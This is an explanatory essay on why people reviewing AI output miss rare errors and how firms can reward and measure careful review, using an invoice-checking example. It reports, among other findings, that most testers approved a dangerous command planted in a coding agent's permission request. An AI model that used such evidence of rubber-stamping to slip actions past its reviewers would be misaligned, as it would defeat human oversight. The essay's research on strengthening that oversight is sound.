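*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a widely retold experiment that predates today's AI agents, starts from a model in which a recruiter either follows an AI's recommendation or makes an effort and always finds the right answer. If avoiding the effort is worth a fifth as much as a right decision, the recruiter checks a candidate only when, given the AI's recommendation, the chance that the candidate is good is between 20 and 80 per cent. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so recruiters check fewer of them. Recruiters make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everyone, or with a perfect one, but they make some with an AI in between. This result depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong.

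To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software job, judging only whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and up to 20 dollars more for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AI tools, which their instructions described as right in about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of cases. The results below exclude the first 12 résumés, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

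| | No AI | 75 per cent AI | 85 per cent AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about one and a half times as long on each résumé as the others. Those with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work more, rather than the better one making them work less. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many times they clicked to open parts of a résumé.

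The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The two groups' accuracy differed by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion that people did better with the weaker AI rests mainly on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The difference on that measure is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controls for).

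Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters' real failing was overriding the AI. The AI alone was right 85 per cent of the time, while recruiters using it were right 74 per cent of the time. The paper's figures imply that the recruiters departed from the AI on about 26 of every 100 résumés, and were wrong on roughly 18 of those and right on 8. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one altogether, which is consistent with the rule of automating any case in which a person who sees the AI's assessment is less accurate than the AI.

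Collins also points out that the descriptions of the AI tools used different words as well as different percentages. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so it is unclear whether they reacted to the numbers or the words. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

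Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters without AI. In the paper, however, the recruiters with high-quality AI scored about 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is some evidence that people work harder alongside an AI they believe to be weak, but it isn't a good reason for the wholesaler to buy a worse agent.

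### When errors hardly ever come up

Psychologists who study visual search have measured how often people miss a target that rarely appears. Participants look, for example, for a weapon in X-ray images of bags or for a letter T among many Ls, and the researchers vary how often the target is present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when half did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), citing earlier studies in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent.

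Professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. North American breast screening finds cancer in only three or four women in every 1,000, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The message matters* cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of cancers go unnoticed at the initial screening, and research that attributes some of these misses to rarity.

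Caruso and colleagues describe two thresholds that may change as targets become rare: how much evidence people need before they decide that something is a target, and how long they search before giving up. They find that past research mostly points to people demanding more evidence, not to their losing the ability to tell targets from other things. Demanding more evidence is partly sensible, because an odd-looking total is more likely to have an innocent explanation when one invoice in 200 is wrong than when one in 10 is.

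But saved effort cannot be the whole explanation. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the size of its reward. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other remedies that had failed. Filming people made them better at finding targets in general but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Making them wait before answering, or showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, didn't solve the problem either.

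Raising the number of targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T, which was present in 10 per cent of the images. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra images and showed the right answer after each. This helped both the students who saw the extra images in one block, where half contained a T, and those who saw them spread through the task, where all did. In later experiments, the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and it was much weaker for targets that did not resemble the added ones. A reviewer who has recently seen several duplicate bills may therefore get better at spotting duplicates but not missed discounts.

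Feedback can make people less willing to report rare problems. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. People probably come to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers. A message that praises the wholesaler's reviewers for each correct approval could have the same effect.

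How often a reviewer sees an error depends on the firm's routing rules as well as on the agent. Someone who makes 80 careful checks a day finds about 11 errors among the flagged invoices, where 14 per cent are wrong. The monthly random sample of 200 unflagged invoices contains only about 1.3 errors. If reviewers miss 35 per cent of the errors in the sample and the wholesaler assumes they miss 10 per cent, it will estimate the error rate at about 0.48 per cent when the true rate is 0.67 per cent. The wholesaler could reduce this problem by mixing the sample in with the flagged invoices and not telling reviewers which are which.

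These experiments are only a rough guide to office work. Most compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time, which is far above any error rate a firm would accept, and finding a shape in a picture is different from comparing two documents. But the screening tasks do resemble office work in one respect, because a medical image, like an invoice, stays in view until the person checking it moves on. *Use-inspired basic research* contrasts these tasks with older studies of vigilance, in which people watched for a signal that soon disappeared.

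### Following an AI when it is wrong

Researchers can measure misplaced trust by comparing how people do with and without AI help on the cases the AI gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this with 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. But the study also found that people who were directly shown the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

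The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the AI's output may matter. Software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans helps when the marks are right but does harm when they are wrong. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks. Letting people choose whether to see the marks was less useful, because few asked for them. This supports hiding the agent's "match" label from the wholesaler's reviewers until they have compared the documents.

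People may also check an AI's work less when it looks polished. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed almost 10,000 conversations with its Claude models and found that fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when the model produced something like a document or a small app. The analysis covered only what people wrote in the conversation, and they may well check a finished document elsewhere.

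People often say they check less deliberately, to save effort. Those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts suggest that people who check little do not always trust the AI blindly, but interviews are a poor way to detect drifting attention, because people can hardly report errors they failed to notice.

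### What a high approval rate can mean

Coding agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve them by reflex. Users look more carefully at the agent's plans and reject 39 per cent of them.

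A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because it also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If fewer than 3 per cent of requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97 per cent. Plans are also a poor comparison, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

At the wholesaler, where 2 per cent of invoices contain an error, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors and never rejects a correct invoice approves 98.2 per cent of invoices. One who catches only 40 per cent of errors approves 99.2 per cent. A rise in the approval rate from 98.2 to 99.2 per cent could mean that the reviewer has become careless, or that the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.9 per cent and the reviewer is as careful as ever. The approval rate is even less informative when it covers few invoices, because the careful reviewer has about a one in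 six chance of approving 100 in a row.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking carefully either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Some participants rejected advice they knew to be 85 per cent accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right only about 25 per cent of the time. In the fact-checking study, people also overrated their own findings.

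To learn how carefully people review, a firm needs some cases where it already knows the right answer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. These results are much better evidence of careless approval than the rate of 97 per cent.

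But it probably overstates the problem in ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of these requests. The drop over the session could reflect fatigue, habit or the rarity of dangerous commands, and testers who received more than 50 requests may have differed from the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

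Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let a coding agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

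That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions is weak evidence of careful watching. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data cover people who had signed up within the previous few months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have worked this way from the start. Interrupting also suits programming better than payments, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit but the wholesaler may not be able to recover a mistaken payment.

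A firm can look for patterns that improvement in the agent alone would not easily explain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether people accept more of an agent's work as the work becomes more complex, and whether they stop asking for further information when the stakes rise. The wholesaler could compare approvals of simple invoices with approvals of invoices that cover several deliveries. If the agent makes more mistakes on the complicated ones but reviewers approve both kinds equally often, they are probably not looking closely. These comparisons require records of what the agent did and what the reviewer opened, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

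## Rewarding and testing careful review

Some reviewers check too little because looking for rare errors isn't worth the effort to them. Paying them for every case that turns out right would do little to change this, because an accurate AI agent gets nearly every case right by itself. A reviewer who checks nothing would earn almost as much as one who checks everything.

### Why paying for correct results gets expensive

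Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, calculate how fast the cost of such a reward rises. Let p be the probability that the AI makes an error and e the reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their simplest example, e is also the probability that the reviewer finds an error if there is one, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The result is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it. If the firm pays R for each correct result, the reviewer's expected payoff is

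R·(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the expected reward by R·p per unit and the cost of effort by e per unit. The reviewer does best where the two are equal, so a firm that wants effort e must pay

R = e/p.

To get reviewers to find half the errors (e = 0.5), the firm must pay 25 units per correct case when the AI errs on 2 per cent of cases, and 100 units when it errs on 0.5 per cent. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 units either way. Paying for a random sample of cases doesn't help, because the AI is right just as often in the sample as elsewhere.

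Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. A firm might get the best results by combining a good AI with careful people, but find it too expensive to motivate the people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it may then delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a separate model in which the machine that is most accurate alone may not give the best joint performance.

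Suppose a reviewer at the wholesaler, who is already paid for her time, would give up 1 dollar per invoice to avoid the effort of checking it carefully. Careful checks find 90 per cent of errors, and approving without looking finds none. If 2 per cent of invoices contain errors, the firm would have to pay her 1/(0.02 × 0.90), or about 56 dollars, for each invoice that is correct after her review to make careful checking worth her effort. A careful check saves the firm only 9 dollars per invoice on average.

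The reward would be much smaller for the 1,000 invoices that the wholesaler's rules flag, because 14 per cent of them contain errors. About 8 dollars per correct invoice would be enough, and a check saves 63 dollars. For the unflagged invoices, the firm would have to pay 167 dollars to save 3 dollars. Knowledge at Wharton makes the more general point that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

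### Rules that cost less

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, not just a fixed reward per correct case, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. For complicated rules, however, the minimum cost they establish grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, that logarithm rises by about a third, while 1/p quadruples.

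Their proof also requires a single rule that works at every error rate, but a firm can change its rule as the AI improves. For example, it could pay a bonus for each batch of 50 cases without a missed error. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a bonus of 41 units would produce the same effort as before, at an average cost of about half a unit per case. If the rate fell to 0.5 per cent, the firm could lengthen the batch to 200 cases, and the cost per case would stay the same. But a reviewer making that effort would lose about 40 per cent of her bonuses, and once she suspected that she had missed an error, she would have little reason to check the rest of the batch.

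The firm could instead pay for each error the reviewer catches. The bonus must still be 25 units at an error rate of 2 per cent and 100 units at 0.5 per cent, but the firm pays it only when the reviewer finds an error. If she finds half the errors, the average cost is 0.25 units per case at both rates. However, at the lower rate she earns a bonus only once in 400 cases on average, and people who dislike irregular income will want extra pay to accept this. She also profits from the agent's faults. If the agent keeps misreading one supplier's invoices, she can collect a bonus every month until someone fixes the problem.

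Yin and colleagues' own remedy is the seeded error, a known mistake that the firm places among the real cases. They call such a case a sentinel task. The firm pays a bonus b for each seeded error the reviewer corrects. If a share ρ of cases is seeded, the reviewer chooses

e = ρ·b.

The formula no longer includes the AI's error rate. With 5 per cent of cases seeded and a bonus of 10 units, effort is again 0.5. The reviewer corrects half of the seeded cases, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 units per case, however accurate the AI becomes.

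| What the firm pays for | Payment at a 2 per cent error rate | Payment at a 0.5 per cent error rate | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct result | 25 | 100 | 24.75, rising to 99.75 |
| Each batch without errors (50 cases, then 200) | 41 | 165 | 0.50 |
| Each real error caught | 25 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Each seeded error caught | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, seeding is no cheaper than paying for real errors, but the bonuses are smaller and more regular. The firm also knows the right answers in advance, so it learns what reviewers miss. Real errors are common enough among the wholesaler's flagged invoices to reward directly. Among the unflagged ones, the bonus for each real error would have to be 167 dollars, while about 22 dollars would be enough if 5 per cent of the cases were seeded.

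This comparison leaves out the cost of paying people to prepare and review the seeded cases. The wholesaler must also make sure it never pays a seeded invoice that a reviewer misses. A bonus for catches alone would reward a reviewer who rejected everything, so the firm should pay the bonus only if she correctly says what is wrong, and should count the good invoices she rejects.

### What the paradox depends on

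The most important assumption is limited liability, which here means that pay cannot fall below zero. Without it, the firm could pay a flat wage and fine the reviewer 25 units for every missed error. At an error rate of 2 per cent, this would produce an effort of 0.5, and the reviewer would lose only 0.25 units per case on average. Fines would remove most of the cost, but employment law in many countries restricts them, and reviewers would want a higher wage to accept the risk.

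The threat of dismissal can work like a large fine if the job pays better than the reviewer's alternatives. But the firm still has to find out that she has been missing errors, which can take months if errors are rare. Seeded errors can shorten that time even if the firm pays no bonus for catching them.

The model also leaves out professional norms. Many people check carefully because they take pride in their work or don't want to let colleagues down, and a firm that can rely on this needs to pay less for effort. Knowledge at Wharton argues that norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but gives no data on how much they contribute.

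Finally, the firm may be able to observe part of the effort. The wholesaler could have reviewers type in the quantity from the delivery note before they approve an invoice. It would then know they had opened the note, and could make their pay depend on opening it, no matter how rare errors were. It still wouldn't know whether they had thought about why the quantity differed from the order.

The seeded-error remedy assumes that reviewers cannot tell seeded cases from ordinary ones. In the example, if reviewers think an invoice has a 4 per cent chance of being seeded, rather than 5, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always recognise a seeded case before making any effort, they have no reason to check the others. Yin and colleagues therefore favour reusing real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. Altering correct output is an easier way to produce many seeded errors,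 but they may not look like the AI's own.

Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations of data labelling, where it reached the same statistical precision as other methods for roughly 70 to 80 per cent less money. The simulated workers responded to bonuses as the theory predicts, but real reviewers might not.

### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested how people respond when they can earn a bonus for making their own judgement instead of accepting an AI's. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer if

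P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two P's are the chances of being right, λ is the cost of thinking, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If thinking costs the equivalent of 1 penny, a correct answer earns 6 pence and there is no penalty, a rational person will accept the answer of an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

The researchers recruited 180 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned 60 to each of three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose a category themselves. The AI was better than people on a third of the pictures, worse on a third and about equal on the rest. Participants could earn up to 1.80 pounds under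 every scheme, on top of a fixed 1 pound.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 6 pence | 3 pence | 3 pence |
| Bonus for choosing correctly oneself | – | 3 pence | 6 pence |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Approximate number correct | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

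Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people simply accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus did best on the pictures where people had an advantage over the AI, raising accuracy there from 50 to 57 per cent. But people offered this bonus completed 7 per cent fewer pictures than those without a bonus, so they gave fewer correct answers in the time available. Holstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the slowdown to a higher mental load.

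The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but this is doubtful. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The weighted test appears to treat the sample as much larger than it was. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer is far too large for this to matter.

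Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve a picture themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Answers of this kind were more common with a bonus on every picture (45 per cent) than with no bonus (17 per cent). These figures probably include people who thought about the picture and agreed with the AI, but several participants wrote that they had done it for the money.

If the wholesaler paid its reviewer for each written comment on an invoice, she could do something similar by writing "quantities checked" on all of them without checking them. A bonus for finding an error would be harder to earn without examining the invoices.

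### What airports have learned from false weapons

Airports have used seeded errors for many years, in a practice called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and the screener learns straight away that the threat was fictional. This gives screeners more targets to find and lets managers see how many they miss. According to *Aviation Security*, Grover's (2016) Senate testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), screeners in the United States who fall below a monthly target must take remedial training. Many airports that follow European Union rules also make such screeners pass a test before they return to work.

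Some evidence suggests that this helps. Becker and colleagues mention research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But US performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

Projected images do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of them. They judged that 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats projected into bags. The raters had been taught what flaws to look for, so screeners probably notice fewer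 of them at work. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs better images.

Recognisable seeds also inflate the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers in Yin and colleagues' example recognise a third of the seeded errors at a glance and catch all of them. Any other case is now less likely to be seeded, so their effort on it falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. The firm measures a catch rate of 56 per cent on its seeded errors, but reviewers find only 34 per cent of the real ones. The airport's average hit rate of 88 per cent in the study may therefore overstate the share of real weapons its screeners would find.

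The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also had trouble running its tests. According to Grover, nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no projection results in the 2013 financial year. Software problems had forced TSA to turn the projections off on some new X-ray machines for long periods. In another programme, local staff arranged for people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff, and TSA concluded that its earlier results were unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security* noted that TSA later took steps to improve the tests. This is a reason for the wholesaler not to let its head of accounts payable choose the seeded errors for her own department and report the results.

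In 2017 TSA concluded that the projections were effective at keeping screeners vigilant but poor at showing what training they needed, because the images appeared at random. GAO accepted this conclusion in *Aviation Security*. A firm that wants to know which errors its reviewers find hard to catch could instead plant a set number of each kind, such as ten duplicate bills and ten missed discounts.

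The mix of seeded errors also matters, because seeding one kind helps people much less with other kinds. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students looked for two rare letters, one of which made up 80 per cent of the seeded targets. The share of real targets they found rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for that letter. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be due to chance.

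Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a seeded target. The support for this is modest, because seeding with this feedback did not help significantly more than seeding without it. But the feedback shows reviewers which seeded errors they missed, and it avoids frequent praise for correct approvals, which can make people less willing to report a problem.

### When speed pays better than care

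A firm can undo all this by rewarding something else more strongly. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which a worker divides attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for attention, rewarding the easily measured one draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose the wholesaler pays its reviewers 4 dollars per invoice instead of an hourly wage. A reviewer who spends 6 minutes on each invoice earns 40 dollars an hour and catches 90 per cent of errors. If she spends 3 minutes, she earns 80 dollars an hour but catches, say, 60 per cent. The firm pays 4,000 dollars for the 1,000 flagged invoices either way. But reviewers who hurry find 84 of the 140 errors instead of 126, and the extra misses cost the firm 21,000 dollars.

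Holmström and Milgrom show that when an employer cannot measure an important task, it may do best to offer weaker rewards for the other tasks, or a fixed wage. For reviewers, this would mean paying them by the hour and not ranking them by output. Bonuses for catching seeded errors could also draw effort away from unmeasured work. A reviewer who earns 22 dollars for each seeded error she catches may spend less time telling IT about a recurring fault, because nobody pays her for that.

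*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes very short reviews at the American health insurer Cigna. According to the article, software flagged claims when the treatment did not match the diagnosis on a list, and Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the wholesaler's head of accounts could approve a month's 10,000 invoices in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple sorting tool that did not use AI.

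In 2024 a former Cigna doctor, Debby Day, told ProPublica that the company had tracked its doctors' productivity and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She said she took time to check cases prepared by nurses because she kept finding mistakes, while some colleagues quickly approved whatever the nurses recommended. Cigna said it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp denials. A productivity target would give someone who reviews an AI agent's work the same reason to hurry.

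### When colleagues no longer watch each other

In many workplaces, each person sees whether the previous one did a proper job, and this helps keep people careful, as pay does. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models what happens when an AI replaces one worker in such a chain. In the model, workers act in sequence, and each earns a bonus only if the whole project succeeds. If one shirks, the next notices and shirks too, and so on down the line. The prospect of this collapse helps keep everyone working, so the firm can pay smaller bonuses.

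Suppose a project with three workers has an 80 per cent chance of success if all of them make an effort, 40 per cent if two do, 20 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if nobody does. Effort costs each worker 1 unit. If the second worker shirks, the third does too, and the chance of success falls from 80 to 20 per cent. A bonus of 1/0.6, or 1.67 units, is therefore enough to get the second worker to make an effort. If an AI that always does its part replaces the third worker, the chance of success falls only to 40 per cent when the second worker shirks, so the firm must raise the bonus to 1/0.4, or 2.5 units.

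The firm may still save money because it no longer pays the third worker, but it will overestimate the saving if it counts only that person's wages. In the model, the firm does best to replace workers at random from time to time, but never the middle one, who watches the first worker and is watched by the last. It would even prefer an AI that sometimes shirks in response to others' shirking over one that always works. A real firm could more easily have the agent stop and raise an alarm when the previous step looks careless.

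Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, reach a related result for people who earn bonuses when an investment succeeds. A better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so success is weaker evidence of effort. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 unit and raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. To motivate effort, the firm must offer a bonus of 3.33 units. The worker then expects to receive 2.67 units, 1.67 more than the effort costs. Economists call this surplus a rent. If a better AI raises the two chances to 60 and 90 per cent, the bonus stays the same but the rent rises to 2 units.

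The worker in this example gains from better AI, but only until it is good enough for the firm to manage without her. Colliard and Zhao find that replacing her at that point can leave investors better off while reducing the total value produced, because her rent is a cost to the firm but not to society. Both models are theoretical, and neither measures how large these effects are in practice. Firms can also influence effort in ways the models leave out, such as making the reviewer's job more interesting.

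### Measuring the quality of review

To know whether a reward or a change in procedure has worked, a firm has to measure how well people review. The most direct measure is the share of seeded errors they catch. If a reviewer at the wholesaler finds 45 of 50, her measured rate is 90 per cent, but her true rate on such errors could plausibly be between 78 and 97 per cent. A colleague who finds 40 of 50 may be just as careful. The wholesaler should be slow to rank individuals by a month's results, and could instead pool several months or look at the whole team. If the seeded errors are easier to find than real ones, the measure will overstate how well people catch real errors, however much data the firm collects.

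Independent re-review tests a reviewer on real errors. A second person checks some of the same invoices without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the second reviewer checks 200 flagged invoices and finds 25 errors, 22 of which the first reviewer also found, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 22/25, or 88 per cent. This check costs 800 dollars and can reveal kinds of errors that nobody thought to seed.

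But the calculation leaves out errors that both reviewers miss. If one error in ten is a forgery that neither can recognise, the first reviewer's true catch rate is about 79 per cent. The estimate will also be too high if the two discuss difficult invoices, or if the second reviewer looks only for obvious mistakes. A firm cannot assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed. Becker and colleagues note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether two people searching the same images miss fewer rare targets than one.

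Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can record it for every invoice. Very short times expose careless reviews, because nobody can compare an invoice, a purchase order and a delivery note in two seconds. Longer times are a poor guide to care, because an experienced reviewer may be both faster and more accurate than a new one, and an invoice can stay open on the screen while the reviewer does something else. If the wholesaler announced a minimum of 4 minutes, many reviews would probably last just over 4 minutes. It would learn more by not rewarding time spent and by asking about the fastest approvals, starting with those where the payment later turned out to be wrong.

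## How the prospect of blame changes a reviewer's decisions

A reviewer who finds a doubtful invoice still has to decide what to do about it, and she may be thinking partly of what will happen to her if she gets it wrong. Suppose the wholesaler's agent recommends a payment. The reviewer can follow the recommendation or override it by holding the payment until somebody has called the supplier. Paying a wrong invoice costs the firm 500 dollars, as before, and holding a correct one costs, say, 50 dollars in staff time and annoyance to the supplier.

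| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows it and pays | No loss | Firm loses $500 |
| Reviewer overrides it and holds | Firm loses $50 | No loss |

If the reviewer thinks the agent is wrong with probability p, a hold is better for the firm when p × 500 > (1 − p) × 50, which means when p is above 9 per cent. But the reviewer doesn't pay for these losses. She risks blame instead. Let F be the blame she expects for wrongly following the agent, and O the blame for wrongly overriding it. She keeps her expected blame lowest by overriding when

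p > O/(F + O).

| Blame for a wrong payment (F) | Blame for a needless hold (O) | She holds the payment if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 per cent, as the firm would want |
| 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 3 | 75 per cent |
| 100 | 1 | 1 per cent |

Blaming the reviewer equally for wrong payments and needless holds makes her too deferential here, because a wrong payment costs the firm ten times as much as a needless hold. She will pay an invoice that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, at an average cost to the firm of 150 dollars, when a hold would have cost an average of 35. Blaming her 100 times as much for a wrong payment as for a needless hold makes her too cautious. She would hold every flagged invoice, because each still has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing an error even after a careful check finds nothing.

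Blame also depends on which mistakes are discovered. A supplier whose payment is late will phone within days, while a missed discount may never be noticed. If a wrong payment brings the reviewer 10 times as much blame as a needless hold, but the firm traces only one wrong payment in five back to her, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, and she holds a payment only when the chance that it is wrong is above 33 per cent. If she loses nothing by passing the invoice to her manager, she can avoid both kinds of blame by doing so. Nearly all the managers in the control group of the organisation-chart experiment chose a second review when it was free.

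### How mock jurors judge people who overrule an AI

The clearest measurements of this kind of blame come from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, and in the other four the radiologist had used an AI that either caught the problem or also missed it. Some participants were also told how often the AI made mistakes.

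In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Just over 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Jurors may have been stricter partly because, as Bernstein thinks, people tend to regard AI as magic and infallible. But they also had a sensible reason, since a bleed that a program found must have been visible on the scan. Another result fits this reading. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to a third once jurors learned what share of its all-clears were wrong. If few were wrong, jurors could infer that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

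Every juror in the experiment judged a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much jurors would blame a radiologist who followed the AI's false alarm and withheld a treatment the patient needed.

Bernstein's team then tested whether a different procedure would reduce the blame. In every version of the case in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. Some jurors heard that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others heard that the radiologist looked first without AI and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of jurors who heard about one look found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53 per cent of those who heard about two.

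The second look takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it would help when the AI misses the abnormality. It could add little work for the wholesaler. If the software already hides the agent's "match" mark until the reviewer has compared the documents, it can also record her first judgement. A reviewer who later has to defend an override could then use that record to show that she had examined the invoice for herself.

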